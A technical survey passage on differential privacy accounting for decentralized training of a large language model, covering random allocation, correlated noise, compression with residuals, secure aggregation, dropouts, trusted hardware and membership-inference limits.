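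Despite the similarity, a peer can't assume that the same accountant is valid. Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, prove that Rényi calculations for Poisson sampling remain valid for random allocation when a record is removed and the order is a whole number of 2 or more. But numerical accountants, which compose the full loss distribution, can give an invalid result if they treat random allocation as Poisson sampling. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) describes a faster accountant designed for random allocation. The peer also needs to check which version of random allocation its software uses, because some programs choose all $k$ steps freely, while others pick a position in the first pass and repeat it in every later one (*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*, 2026).

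Truncated Poisson sampling and random allocation correct the accounting, but both still require the peer to hide its choices.

### Correlated noise

A trainer can also reduce the damage from noise without hiding its batches. The model depends on the running total of the gradients, so the noise in that total matters more than the noise in any one message. In matrix factorisation methods, the trainer chooses the noise for each message so that it partly cancels the noise in earlier messages.

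Suppose a peer sends two messages, adding $z_1$ to the first and $z_2 - 0.5z_1$ to the second, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent noise vectors. The noise in the total is $0.5z_1 + z_2$, which has a variance of 1.25 per entry (in units of $\sigma^2$), compared with 2 for independent noise. An attacker who knows the scheme can add half of the first message to the second, which cancels $z_1$ and leaves half of the first clipped sum in the result, along with $z_2$. The attacker then has two independent measurements of any record in the first message, one at full strength and one at half, so that record's $\mu$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} = 1.12$. If the peer raises all its noise by 12% to compensate, the variance of the total is 1.56, still about a fifth lower than with independent noise.

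For a longer run, let each row of $G$ hold one clipped sum and each row of $Z$ one independent noise vector. The peer sends

$$G + A^{-1}Z,$$

where $A$ is a public matrix that has only zeros above its diagonal. In the example, its rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. An attacker can multiply the messages by $A$ to get $AG + Z$, which is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism. A record used only in step $j$ changes $AG$ by at most $C$ times the length of column $j$ of $A$, so the peer can calculate $\mu$ directly. Nothing in this calculation requires secret batches.

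The peer does need to control how often it uses each record and how many steps separate those uses. In a banded matrix, each column has nonzero entries in at most $b$ consecutive rows. If at least $b$ steps separate any two uses of a record, the affected rows don't overlap, and $k$ uses multiply $\mu$ by at most $\sqrt{k}$. A peer that goes through its corpus four times in the same order meets this condition as long as each pass takes at least $b$ steps. The bound holds even if every rival knows the order.

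Recent work combines banded matrices with hidden sampling to lower $\varepsilon$ further. In *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026), the trainer samples at random but waits a minimum number of steps before reusing a record. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) does the same with random allocation and proposes three ways to choose the steps. If a rival learns the batches, this amplification is lost, but the guarantee calculated from the matrix alone still holds if the schedule keeps the required spacing.

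## Local steps, compression and carried-over residuals

The accounting so far applies when each message is a sum of clipped gradients plus noise. A pseudo-gradient instead results from many local steps, and in a run like Covenant-72B the peer also compresses it and saves what compression leaves out for later. The privacy guarantee depends on where in this process the peer clips and adds noise.

### Noise in every step or once per round

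A peer can run DP-SGD inside the round, passing only a noisy sum of clipped gradients to its optimiser in each local step. The pseudo-gradient is then a post-processing of these noisy sums, and the privacy unit is one sequence. A sequence used in only one step has $\mu = C/\sigma$, whether the round has 30 steps or 500, and using it in $k$ steps multiplies $\mu$ by $\sqrt{k}$.

This calculation covers the release of all 30 noisy gradients, although the recipients see only their combined effect. If later steps did not react to the sequence, the 30 noise vectors would add up to noise of $\sqrt{30}\,\sigma$, and $\mu$ would be 5.5 times smaller. In a neural network the later steps do react, so a peer can't claim this smaller $\mu$ without a limit on how strongly they react.

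Alternatively, the peer can run the local steps unchanged, clip the finished update to a length $S$ and add noise once. The privacy unit is then the peer's whole dataset, because no choice of data can make the update longer than $S$. The number of local steps doesn't affect the sensitivity, but it affects how many messages the peer sends. All 4,600 messages depend on the dataset, so the total $\mu$ is $\sqrt{4{,}600}\,S/\sigma$, or $68\,S/\sigma$. With 300 local steps per round, the peer would send 460 messages for the same text, and the total would be $21\,S/\sigma$. This method adds more noise than necessary if the peer only wants to hide single sequences, because the noise has to match the length of the entire update.

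It is tempting to combine the two by clipping every sequence's gradient but adding noise only at the end of the round. Suppose the peer uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and averages over 192 sequences. A sequence in the first step moves the local model by at most $\eta C/192$, and a peer might take this as the sensitivity. But the other 29 steps now start from a slightly different model, so the gradients of all the other sequences change too. Each later average has length at most $C$ and could in the worst case reverse, so the update could change by

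$$\frac{\eta C}{192} + 29 \cdot 2\eta C \approx 58\,\eta C,$$

about 11,000 times the naive figure. This limit follows from the clipping lengths alone and is not a published theorem. Real models probably stay far below it, but a peer would need a proof to use a smaller number. Noise in every step avoids the difficulty, because later steps then depend on the sequence only through noisy gradients.

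### Noisy-FedAvg and the number of rounds

*Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that add noise once per round. In Noisy-FedAvg, each client takes $K$ local steps, clips the gradient in each step to length $V$ and adds Gaussian noise to the model it uploads. A server averages the uploads. Noisy-FedProx works the same way but also pulls the local model towards the shared one in every step. Neighbouring datasets differ in one sample.

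With a constant step size $\eta$, replacing one sample can at most reverse each of the client's $K$ local steps, so it changes the client's update by up to $2\eta VK$. One message therefore has $\mu = 2\eta VK/\sigma$, and composition over $T$ rounds multiplies this by $\sqrt{T}$. Sun and colleagues argue that the final averaged model reveals much less than the composed $\mu$ implies. Their bound levels off as the number of rounds increases. It depends on a smoothness constant $L$, which limits how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. For $\eta L = 0.001$ and $K = 30$, the bound never exceeds 8.2 times the $\mu$ of a single round, whereas composition gives 68 times after 4,600 rounds.

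The result for constant step sizes can't be right as stated, because a simple case contradicts it. Take a single client whose loss is a straight slope, so that the gradient has length $V$ everywhere, and let the other version of the sample reverse its direction. A straight slope satisfies any smoothness limit. After $T$ rounds the two possible models are $2\eta VKT$ apart, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma$. This gives

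$$\mu = \frac{2\eta VKT}{\sqrt{T}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{T}\cdot\frac{2\eta VK}{\sigma},$$

which is the composition result and grows without limit. The counterexample is not in the paper. It also works against the bound for Noisy-FedProx, because the shared model that anchors each round drifts along the slope too. Sun and colleagues list an earlier bounded result for strongly convex losses. Those curve upwards everywhere, so each step pulls both models back towards a minimum and old differences fade. A straight slope has no such pull.

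The privacy loss does stay bounded if the step size shrinks fast enough while the noise stays the same. If the step size in successive rounds is $\eta$, $\eta/2$, $\eta/3$ and so on, the $\mu$ of each message falls in the same proportion, and ordinary composition gives a total of

$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots} \approx 1.28$$

times the $\mu$ of the first message. For this schedule Sun and colleagues' formula approaches 1.41 times. The composition figure is lower and also covers every message, whereas theirs covers only the final model. A participant in Covenant-72B can read every upload, so a peer there would need the composition figure in any case. The drawback of the schedule is that the later updates become tiny compared with the noise.

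Despite the counterexample, Noisy-FedProx has a separate advantage. If the pull has strength $a$ and the step size is small enough, no update can be longer than $V/a$, however many local steps the client takes. In an image classification test, a pull of 0.1 lowered the measured sensitivity from 31.3 to 18.5 and left accuracy at about 61%. A pull of 1 lowered the sensitivity to 6.3, but accuracy fell to 56%.

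Sun and colleagues also ran attacks. At a noise level of 0.1, the success rate for inferring a hidden attribute on the CIFAR-10 images rose from 20.4% after 100 rounds to 42.5% after 500 and was still climbing, although they interpret their attack results as evidence that leakage stabilises.

### How a record outlives its round

Even with the right sensitivity for each round, the calculated total privacy loss will be wrong if a peer carries exact information about its text into later rounds. Covenant-72B's peers carry such information in both the local optimiser and the residual.

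The optimiser, AdamW, follows a running average of the gradients, which it updates at each step by adding 0.1 times the new gradient to 0.9 times the old average. Lidin and colleagues move this average off the chips while the peer prepares its message, then load it back for the next round. A gradient therefore has a weight of 0.1 in its own step, 0.09 in the next, 0.081 in the one after, and so on. For a sequence in the last step of a round, 90% of this total weight falls in later rounds. The share is 4% for a sequence in the first step and averages 29% over all 30 steps. These shares follow from the published settings. AdamW also keeps a running average of squared gradients, in which each squared gradient's weight fades more slowly and is still about a fifth of its original value after 30 steps.

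Momentum of this kind doesn't hide the gradients. *Decentralized Optimization with Amplified Privacy via Efficient Communication* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers an algorithm that shares its model after every step. An attacker who knows the settings can work out the running sum from successive models, then subtract the decayed previous sum to get the new gradient. If the sum for one parameter goes from 10 to 12 and the decay factor is 0.9, the new gradient is $12 - 0.9 \times 10 = 3$. Covenant's 30 hidden steps and its compression prevent this simple subtraction, but they don't remove the old gradients from the new message.

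The residual lasts longer. An entry the peer doesn't send keeps 95% of its value each round, so about half remains after 14 rounds and 1% after 90.

If the peer chose in advance which positions to send, the residual would only spread a record's influence over several messages. Suppose a record contributes (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The peer sends the first entry immediately and the second a round later, when it has shrunk to 0.76. With $\sigma = 1$, the total $\mu$ is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.76^2} = 0.97$, slightly less than the 1 that would result from sending both entries together. The peer would be safe if it counted the full length of 1 in the first round, but if it counted only the entry it sent, it would report a $\mu$ of 0.6, which is too low.

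Top-k removes this safety, because a record can also change which positions the peer sends. Suppose the peer sends only one entry, and the values without the record are (5, 4.9). The peer sends the 5 and stores the 4.9. If the record adds 0.2 to the second entry, the peer sends the 5.1 and stores the 5. The record's contribution has length 0.2, but the two messages, (5, 0) and (0, 5.1), are about 7.1 apart.

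The difference carries over into the next round. If the next pseudo-gradient is zero, the peer sends 4.66 from the second position without the record, or 4.75 from the first position with it. These messages are 6.7 apart, even though the peer did not use the record in that round. Privacy accounting that covers only the round in which the record was used omits this loss.

### Adding noise before compression

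A peer can solve both problems by adding noise before it compresses and storing only noisy values. Let $\widetilde{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$ be the pseudo-gradient after noise. The peer then computes

$$u_r^{(t)} = \widetilde{\Delta}_r^{(t)} + \beta\, e_r^{(t)}, \qquad \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(u_r^{(t)})\big), \qquad e_r^{(t+1)} = u_r^{(t)} - \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}.$$

The following proof applies the published post-processing property to Covenant's equations.

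1. The residual starts at zero, so it contains no private information.
2. Suppose that in some round the residual depends on the private text only through earlier noisy pseudo-gradients. The peer adds a new noisy pseudo-gradient to it, so $u$ also depends on the text only through noisy values.
3. The peer computes the message and the next residual from $u$ alone, so the same is true of them, and the argument repeats for every later round.

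All the messages are therefore post-processing of the noisy pseudo-gradients, so selection, rounding and the residual add no privacy loss. A sequence that the peer uses in one round counts only once towards the privacy loss, even if traces of it reappear 50 rounds later.

The optimiser's running averages need the same care. If the peer adds noise in every local step, AdamW receives only noisy gradients, so its averages can safely carry over to the next round. If the peer adds noise once per round, it has to reset the averages before the next round or rebuild them from noisy values.

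This requires the peer to add noise to all 72.7 billion entries, although it sends only one in 64. The noise also affects which entries are selected. In a block of 4,096 entries that contain only noise, the 64 largest in magnitude exceed about 2.4 standard deviations, so a much weaker signal will rarely be enough by itself to get an entry selected. The residual partly compensates, because if an entry goes unsent for many rounds, a constant signal in it builds up to 20 times its one-round size, while independent noise builds up to only 3.2 times.

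### Adding noise after selection

A peer could save effort by choosing the entries first and adding noise only to their values. In the example with 5 and 4.9, the chosen position then reveals the record to anyone who knows the rest of the text. No amount of noise on the values can prevent this, so the message has no finite $\varepsilon$ at any useful $\delta$. Covenant-72B uses 12 of each entry's 14 bits to store its position, so 86% of the message would have no protection.

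Huo and colleagues add noise before momentum and Top-k, which is the safe order. They then argue that a message with $k$ of $d$ entries has lower sensitivity and so needs less noise. Their theorem multiplies the noise variance by $k/d$. With Covenant's compression, this would cut the noise to an eighth.

The proof seems to have two gaps. It compares neighbouring datasets at the same positions, although Top-k selects those positions based on the data. It also leaves out the entries that an agent doesn't send, which stay in the agent's local model and can enter later messages. The post-processing argument doesn't justify this reduction in noise. With an eighth of the noise, a planned $\mu$ of 1 becomes 8, and at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the $\varepsilon$ that the peer can prove rises from 4.38 to about 65.

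The gaps also affect the experiments. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy at a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1 rose from 89.6% to 93.4% when the agents cut their communication to 32%. The runs with less communication also used less noise, so they may not have been as private as the others.

### Published methods for error feedback

"Error feedback" means storing what an update left out and reusing it later. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combine a related method with differential privacy in *SoteriaFL*. They prefer to add noise before compressing because this order works with any compressor. A client that compresses first needs specially designed noise, or the noise may cancel the savings in communication.

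In SoteriaFL, each client keeps a reference vector. The client adds noise to its gradient, subtracts the reference, compresses the difference and sends the result. It then adds a fraction of that result to the reference. The reference is built only from values the client has already sent, so a recipient could compute it too, and nothing private carries over. Li and colleagues prove an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee for each client's records.

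The convergence proof requires a compressor that is correct on average, such as one that keeps random entries and scales them up. Top-k doesn't meet this condition. The experiments used ten clients, small models and a random 5% of the entries, with $\delta = 10^{-3}$. In the MNIST test, each client had 6,000 images, so $\delta$ was six times one over the number of records, far above the usual recommendation.

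In *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023) take the riskier approach of keeping an exact residual. Their method, DiceSGD, stores what clipping removes. For example, if it clips a gradient of (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), it adds the remaining (2.4, 3.2), divided by the batch size, to the residual. Adding the whole residual to the next update would remove the limit on a record's later influence, so DiceSGD first clips the residual to a length of at most $C_2$, then adds it to the update along with noise. It never releases the residual itself.

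Ordinary composition doesn't cover this hidden state, so Zhang and colleagues prove an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee with an analysis specific to the algorithm. The guarantee requires more noise than DP-SGD by a constant factor. The theorem assumes random batches of at most a fifth of the data and covers neither Top-k nor several local steps per message, so a Covenant peer could not adopt it as is. A cruder bound needs no such analysis, because two clipped residuals can differ by at most $2C_2$. Over $n$ later messages, the residual therefore adds at most $2C_2\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ to a record's $\mu$.

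The extra noise can be worthwhile. At $\varepsilon = 2$, a model fine-tuned with DiceSGD was 86.3% accurate on CIFAR-100, an image classification task, compared with 79.0% for DP-SGD and 92.0% without differential privacy.

### Compression without noise

Top-k and ordinary rounding involve no randomness, so the same text always produces the same message. If adding one record changes the message, a reader who knows the other records can tell with certainty that it was added. Sending values from random positions doesn't help much, because the values are still exact. Random rounding can satisfy the definition of differential privacy, but Huo and colleagues point out that such guarantees have covered only single iterations, so the privacy loss can build up over a long run.

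The attacks on unprotected gradients also give little reason to rely on compression, since Feng and colleagues' attack still worked despite pruning and TIGER still worked despite 16-bit storage. However, these tests used different compression and far smaller batches than those behind a Covenant message. Covenant's residual also weakens secrecy, because it keeps what the peer leaves out now so that it can be sent later.

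### Activations and returned gradients

In split training, machines such as Agora's workers hold different layers of a model and send activations in one direction and gradients in the other. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes a system whose designers had tested only one direction.

A trusted machine held the text and computed the loss, while an untrusted cloud machine trained the middle layers. Each frame the trusted machine sent had 80 rows of activations, 32 real and 48 decoys taken from other text. It clipped the rows, added noise and scrambled them before sending the frame. The cloud processed all 80 rows and sent back its output, and the trusted machine returned the gradient the cloud needed for training. The loss ignored the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero. In each of nine runs, the cloud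 could use these zeros to identify the real rows in all 4,096 frames.

This exposed the decoys but not the text. An attack on the contents of the rows correctly identified between 0.65 and 1.50 more tokens per hundred than always guessing the most common token, which is right about 5% to 6% of the time.

Politis and Pappas then clipped each row of the returned gradient to length 0.01 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 times that length. They tested this on a version of the system in which the cloud ran four layers. The zeros disappeared in all 1,024 frames of each run, and attacks that combined activations and gradients did no better than always making the same guess. The model's loss on held-out text rose by only about 0.01 nats.

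The noise added by the fix leaves no row exactly zero, so the test for zeros labels all 80 rows as real and is right about 32 of them. The fix may not hide the decoys completely, though, because an attacker could compare the lengths of the rows instead. With 64 entries per row, a real row would be longer than a decoy in about 68% of pairs if the real gradients reach the clipping length, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate follows from the published settings, and Politis and Pappas did not report such a test.

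The formal guarantee is also very weak. One row has a $\mu$ of $1/0.35$, or 2.86, which gives $\varepsilon \approx 16$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If all 32 real rows come from one passage, the passage has a $\mu$ of 16.2 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 200 for a single message. Politis and Pappas describe the system's $\varepsilon$ as "vacuous". They did not measure attacks that combine observations from many training steps, where composition would add most to the privacy loss.

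## Who adds the noise and who can subtract it

So far, each peer has added all the noise needed to protect its message before anyone else could read it. This is safe, but every peer's noise ends up in the shared model. The peers need less noise if a trusted party adds it for all of them, or if each adds a small share and the others see only the total. The privacy guarantee then depends on who sees which messages, and on how much of the noise an attacker knows and can subtract.

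### Four trust arrangements

Researchers distinguish four arrangements.

- In the central arrangement, every peer sends its exact message to an aggregator that all of them trust. The aggregator adds up the messages, adds noise once and releases only the result.
- In the local arrangement, each peer adds enough noise to protect its message on its own, so it doesn't matter who reads it.
- In the distributed arrangement, each peer adds a share of noise that is too small to protect it alone. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation then reveals only the sum of the messages, which contains everyone's noise.
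- In the network arrangement, there is no aggregator. Peers "gossip", which means they average their models with those of a few neighbours, and each peer sees only the messages it receives.

Covenant-72B's participants can read every upload, so only the local arrangement would protect them unless they changed the protocol.

### Twenty peers and one noise target

Suppose 20 peers each clip their message to length $C$ and want each peer's whole contribution protected at $\mu = 1$ per round. The sum then needs noise with variance $C^2$ per entry.

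A central aggregator adds this noise once. In the distributed arrangement, each of the 20 peers adds independent noise with variance $C^2/20$, which sums to $C^2$. In the local arrangement, each peer adds the full $C^2$ to its own message, so the noise in the sum has variance $20C^2$. The standard deviation of the noise, in both the sum and the average, is then $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as large as with central noise. An average with local noise would need 400 peers to be as precise as a 20-peer average with central noise.

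Local noise can therefore hide useful signals even with very many participants. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, describes a Google system with local noise that missed a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

Distributed noise gives the same accuracy as central noise, but each peer knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it. Peers who collude can pool their shares and subtract them all. The table shows the noise that remains to protect an honest peer, with $\varepsilon$ for one round at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

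| Colluding peers | Remaining noise variance | $\mu$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $C^2$ | 1 | 4.38 |
| 1 | $0.95\,C^2$ | 1.03 | 4.5 |
| 10 | $0.5\,C^2$ | 1.41 | 6.6 |
| 19 | $0.05\,C^2$ | 4.47 | 28 |

The accounting should therefore count only the noise of peers who are honest and whose messages reach the sum. If $h$ such peers each add a variance of $s^2$, then

$$\mu = \frac{C}{s\sqrt{h}}.$$

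*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) follows this rule. Its privacy theorem gives nearly the same formula and counts only "trustworthy clients".

The peers have to choose $h$ before they know who is honest. If they are confident only that at least ten of the 20 are honest, each should add $C^2/10$. The average then contains 1.41 times as much noise as in the central arrangement. A peer that trusts nobody else must set $h = 1$, which is the local arrangement.

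Peers could avoid the problem if nobody knew the noise. According to Kairouz and colleagues, some earlier schemes instead had all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret seed, so a single curious client could remove all of it. A safer option is secure multi-party computation, in which several servers jointly draw one noise value that none of them can see. The noise stays hidden as long as no more than a set number of servers collude. However, none of the 22 systems that Capano and colleagues surveyed used this method for noise on gradients, probably because of its overhead.

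Peers can rely less on each other's noise if they add it during local training. If a peer clips its finished update and adds noise once per round, the other peers' noise counts fully toward its privacy guarantee. If it adds noise in every local step instead, its local model is updated on the private text before any other peer's noise is added. The post-processing argument from the previous section then covers only the peer's own noise, so the peer can't cut the noise in each step to a twentieth.

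### How secure aggregation hides a message

The usual method uses masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two peers hold the numbers 7 and 12 and work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. They secretly agree on a random mask, 60. The first adds it and sends 67, and the second subtracts it and sends $12 - 60 = -48$, which is 52 modulo 100. Each message alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, but the sum is $67 + 52 = 119$, or 19 modulo 100. With 20 peers, every pair shares a mask, so each entry needs 190 masks. Anyone can add up the masked messages, so the peers could post them in a public bucket like Covenant's.

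The masks hide individual messages but not the sum. With only two peers, each could subtract its own number from the sum to get the other's. With more peers this is harder, but Shrikanth and colleagues' attack can still recover whole sentences from an average over several clients. The peers therefore need both masks and noise.

They also need noise in whole numbers. A mask hides a value completely because every remainder is equally likely, which requires a finite set of possible values. Ordinary Gaussian noise can take any real value, so it doesn't fit. In the protocol by Kairouz and colleagues, each client

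1. clips its vector and scales it to a fine grid;
2. applies a random rotation that all clients share, which spreads large entries over the whole vector so that the sum rarely exceeds the modulus;
3. rounds each entry at random to a neighbouring whole number, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise;
4. adds discrete Gaussian noise and sends the remainder through secure aggregation.

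Kairouz and colleagues prove that the sum of several discrete Gaussian variables is very close to a discrete Gaussian, though not exactly one. For two variables with a variance of 3, the probability of any outcome differs from that under a true discrete Gaussian by a factor of at most about $1 + 10^{-12}$.

In their experiments, 16 bits per entry were enough to nearly match central Gaussian noise. A larger model needs more bits because it takes a finer grid to keep the sensitivity down. For 72.7 billion entries and $\mu = 1$ per round, their formula implies about 24 bits per entry if rounding is allowed to raise the sensitivity by 1%. Each message would then be about 218 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes in Covenant-72B.

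Covenant's compression doesn't help, because two peers' masks cancel only if both send the same positions, and Top-k picks different positions for each peer. The peers could instead agree on a random 64th of the positions each round. By the same calculation, this would reduce a message to about 3 gigabytes, but they would no longer be sending the largest entries.

Secure aggregation also formally weakens the guarantee, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography. Capano and colleagues note that the usual remedy is to consider only attackers with realistic computing power and add the chance of a break to $\delta$. At a typical security level, this adds a negligible $2^{-128}$ or so.

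### When peers drop out

When a peer disconnects, its share of the noise is lost. Covenant-72B had 20 places per round but an average of 16.9 contributors. If each contributor had added a twentieth of the planned noise variance, a typical round would have fallen 15% short, and $\mu$ would have been 9% higher. Losses from dropouts and collusion add together, so if five of the 20 peers disconnect and five of the rest collude, only ten shares remain.

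*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a cautious solution in which each peer adds enough noise for the sum to have the required variance even if only the minimum number of peers needed to complete the protocol remain. If that minimum is 15, each peer adds noise with variance $C^2/15$. If all 20 peers finish, the sum has a third more variance than it needs.

*Dordis* (2022) describes a way to remove this excess. Each client builds its noise from several pieces, and once the server knows who has dropped out, the remaining clients help it subtract the unneeded pieces. If four clients want a total variance of 1 and up to two may drop out, each adds noise with variance 1/2, made up of pieces with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

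- If nobody drops out, each client reveals the seeds for the pieces of 1/12 and 1/6, which leaves $4 \times 1/4 = 1$.
- If one drops out, the other three reveal only the piece of 1/6, which leaves $3 \times 1/3 = 1$.
- If two drop out, the other two reveal nothing, which leaves $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

A client might also disconnect before revealing its seeds, so the clients split the seeds among themselves in advance, and the others can reconstruct any that are missing. They also need a reliable record of who dropped out. If two had left but the others believed that all four were present, they would reveal too many seeds and leave only half of the intended noise.

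Masks cause a separate problem when a peer disappears after the others have applied the masks they share with it. Those masks don't cancel, and the sum is useless until someone removes them. GOPA, a protocol from *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (2020), uses Gaussian noise of limited size instead of uniformly random masks. Users who have not yet published their values can remove the noise they shared with a missing partner. If they have already published, the leftover noise makes the average less accurate but still usable.

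### Updates that nobody can inspect

Open training runs need to catch participants who send useless or harmful updates. Covenant's validator does this by scoring individual messages, which secure aggregation would prevent. The validator would receive only the sum of the messages, so it couldn't identify who had sent a bad one. It also couldn't reject messages after the upload, as it does now, because the remaining peers' masks would no longer cancel.

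A peer that ignores the clipping limit damages the model but not the other peers' privacy, which depends on their own clipping. A peer that leaves out its noise weakens the other peers' privacy in the same way as a colluding peer. It has a motive to do this, since less noise makes the shared model slightly better, and nobody can see that the noise is missing.

The peers could compromise by aggregating in groups. If 20 peers form four groups of five, the validator sees four sums and can reject a bad one. But each sum needs the full variance of $C^2$, so the total has four times the variance of central noise and twice the standard deviation. Each peer also relies on only four others to keep their noise secret, and if all four collude, only a fifth of the variance still protects that peer's update. With local noise, the validator can inspect every message, although the noise makes it harder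 to tell a good update from a bad one.

### Noise that spreads through a network

In the network arrangement, a peer's data can be better protected from peers further away. Suppose A sends its value plus noise to B, and B averages this with its own noisy value before passing the result to C. The message to C contains half of A's value and half of each peer's noise. If both added noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise that C sees has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. The signal has shrunk more than the noise, so $\mu$ for A's data is 0.71 times as large against C as against B. This advantage disappears if B tells C what it received and added.

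Over many rounds, the same gradients and noise keep returning in different mixtures, which complicates the accounting. Bellet and colleagues write everything an attacker can learn as

$$AG + BZ,$$

where $G$ contains all the gradients, $Z$ contains all the independent noise, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how they mix in the messages the attacker sees. If the attacker or an accomplice knows a noise term, its column in $B$ becomes zero, so that noise no longer counts.

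In tests on networks of 15 to 271 nodes, this accounting lowered the calculated privacy loss between nodes at least three links apart at least a hundredfold compared with an earlier method. The loss is a Rényi divergence, which is proportional to $\mu^2$, so $\mu$ was at least ten times smaller. The guarantee differs for each pair of nodes and covers only what the attacking node can observe. If everyone can read every message, all peers are effectively neighbours and this protection disappears.

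Bellet and colleagues also designed a training method, MAFALDA-SGD, for the local arrangement. Each node correlates its own noise over time, much as a single trainer can, so nodes don't need to share any noise. On a house-price task, its test loss was 31% lower on average than that of other private methods at the same $\varepsilon$. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units, or about 640 parameters. Covenant-72B has roughly a hundred million times as many. A second test, on handwritten characters, used a small convolutional network.

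Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, aim for central accuracy without an aggregator or masks. In their protocol, INCA, each party releases its value in small parts and hides them with temporary noise that it later cancels. To release the number 6 in three parts of 2, it might draw the noise values 5 and −3 and contribute

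$$2 + 5 = 7, \qquad 2 - 5 - 3 = -6, \qquad 2 + 3 = 5.$$

The contributions add up to 6, but no single contribution reveals that total. Between contributions, each party mixes its running total with those of other parties. Each value also contains a little permanent noise, which protects the final average. If a party disconnects early, some temporary noise remains, but less than in protocols that release the whole value at once.

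The proof assumes that all parties follow the protocol and that enough exchanges between honest parties stay hidden. Its conditions fail if parties always use the same neighbours and the attacker sees every message from two honest parties. Changing neighbours helps, and in simulations with 5,000 parties, half of them corrupt, slightly more than 15 messages per party were enough. In a test with 200 parties, where 5% to 20% dropped out, INCA was more accurate than GOPA for the same number of messages. Sabater and colleagues tested only averages of single numbers and trained no model. For a large model, each of the 15 or so messages would have to carry a full-length vector.

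*DPDL* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a method for agents with very different data, has been tested in more realistic training. Each agent computes gradients for its neighbours' models on its own data, then clips them and adds Gaussian noise before sending them. The experiments used 10 to 30 agents and two small image classifiers, LeNet for handwritten digits and a similar network for CIFAR-10 photographs. With 20 agents, unevenly divided data and a stated $\varepsilon$ of 4, the CIFAR-10 model reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the best alternatives.

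However, the privacy proof seems to include noise that an attacker can subtract. Each agent combines the noisy gradients it receives with its own and sends the resulting update to its neighbours. The proof includes the noise from all these gradients, but each neighbour can subtract the gradient it sent. An eavesdropper who has read all the incoming gradients can subtract them all, leaving only the agent's own noise. With ten fully connected agents and equal weights, this remaining noise has a tenth of the variance used in the proof, so $\mu$ for the update would be about 3.2 times as high. The stated $\varepsilon$ is therefore unreliable against the eavesdropper that Yuan and colleagues describe.

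### Secure hardware as the aggregator

Peers that can't agree on a trusted aggregator could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can produce a signed record of the program running inside, so each peer can check the code before sending anything. The peers then send encrypted messages. The program decrypts and clips each one, sums them, adds noise once to the total and releases the result.

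This gives the accuracy of central noise, and no peer holds a share of the noise that it could subtract. Dropouts are easier to handle because the program draws the noise after it knows which messages have arrived. The program can also inspect individual updates, which resolves the conflict with validation. But the peers must trust the chip's manufacturer and accept the risk of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory access.

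The hardware hides the individual messages but not their average. Every peer needs the new shared model to continue training and can calculate the average from two successive versions, so the average still needs noise. Cryptographic methods that keep the whole training process encrypted also need noise, because the finished model can still reveal memorised data. Capano and colleagues found that these methods can be a thousand times slower than ordinary training.

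If the program announces that it rejected a peer's update because of a low score on that peer's private text, the announcement depends on the text, so it needs noise too. The operator must not be able to restart the program and resubmit the same messages, because each run would release the same sum with fresh noise and add to the privacy loss.

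## What epsilon and delta mean for an attacker's chances

Whether a peer's total $\mu$ or $\varepsilon$ gives enough protection depends on what a rival wants to learn from its messages. A rival who already has a copy of a record may want to know whether the peer trained on it, while one who has never seen the record may try to recover it. Noise that makes recovery infeasible can still let a rival easily detect that the peer trained on a known record.

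### Was this record used?

Researchers call this kind of attack membership inference. Suppose a rival has a copy of a memo and suspects that it is in a peer's corpus. The rival measures how far the peer's message extends in the direction of the memo's gradient and raises an alarm above a threshold. In units of $\sigma$, the result is centred on 0 without the memo and on $\mu$ with it. With a threshold of 2.33, the rival raises a false alarm 1% of the time and detects a memo that was present with probability $\Phi(\mu - 2.33)$. For any false-positive rate $\alpha$, the highest possible true-positive rate is

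$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \mu\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$. No test can do better, even if the rival knows every other record. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, tabulate this limit for values of $\mu$ up to 2. The last row below applies the same formula to a VaultGemma sequence whose four uses are known to the observer.

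| $\mu$ | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.48% | 0.06% |
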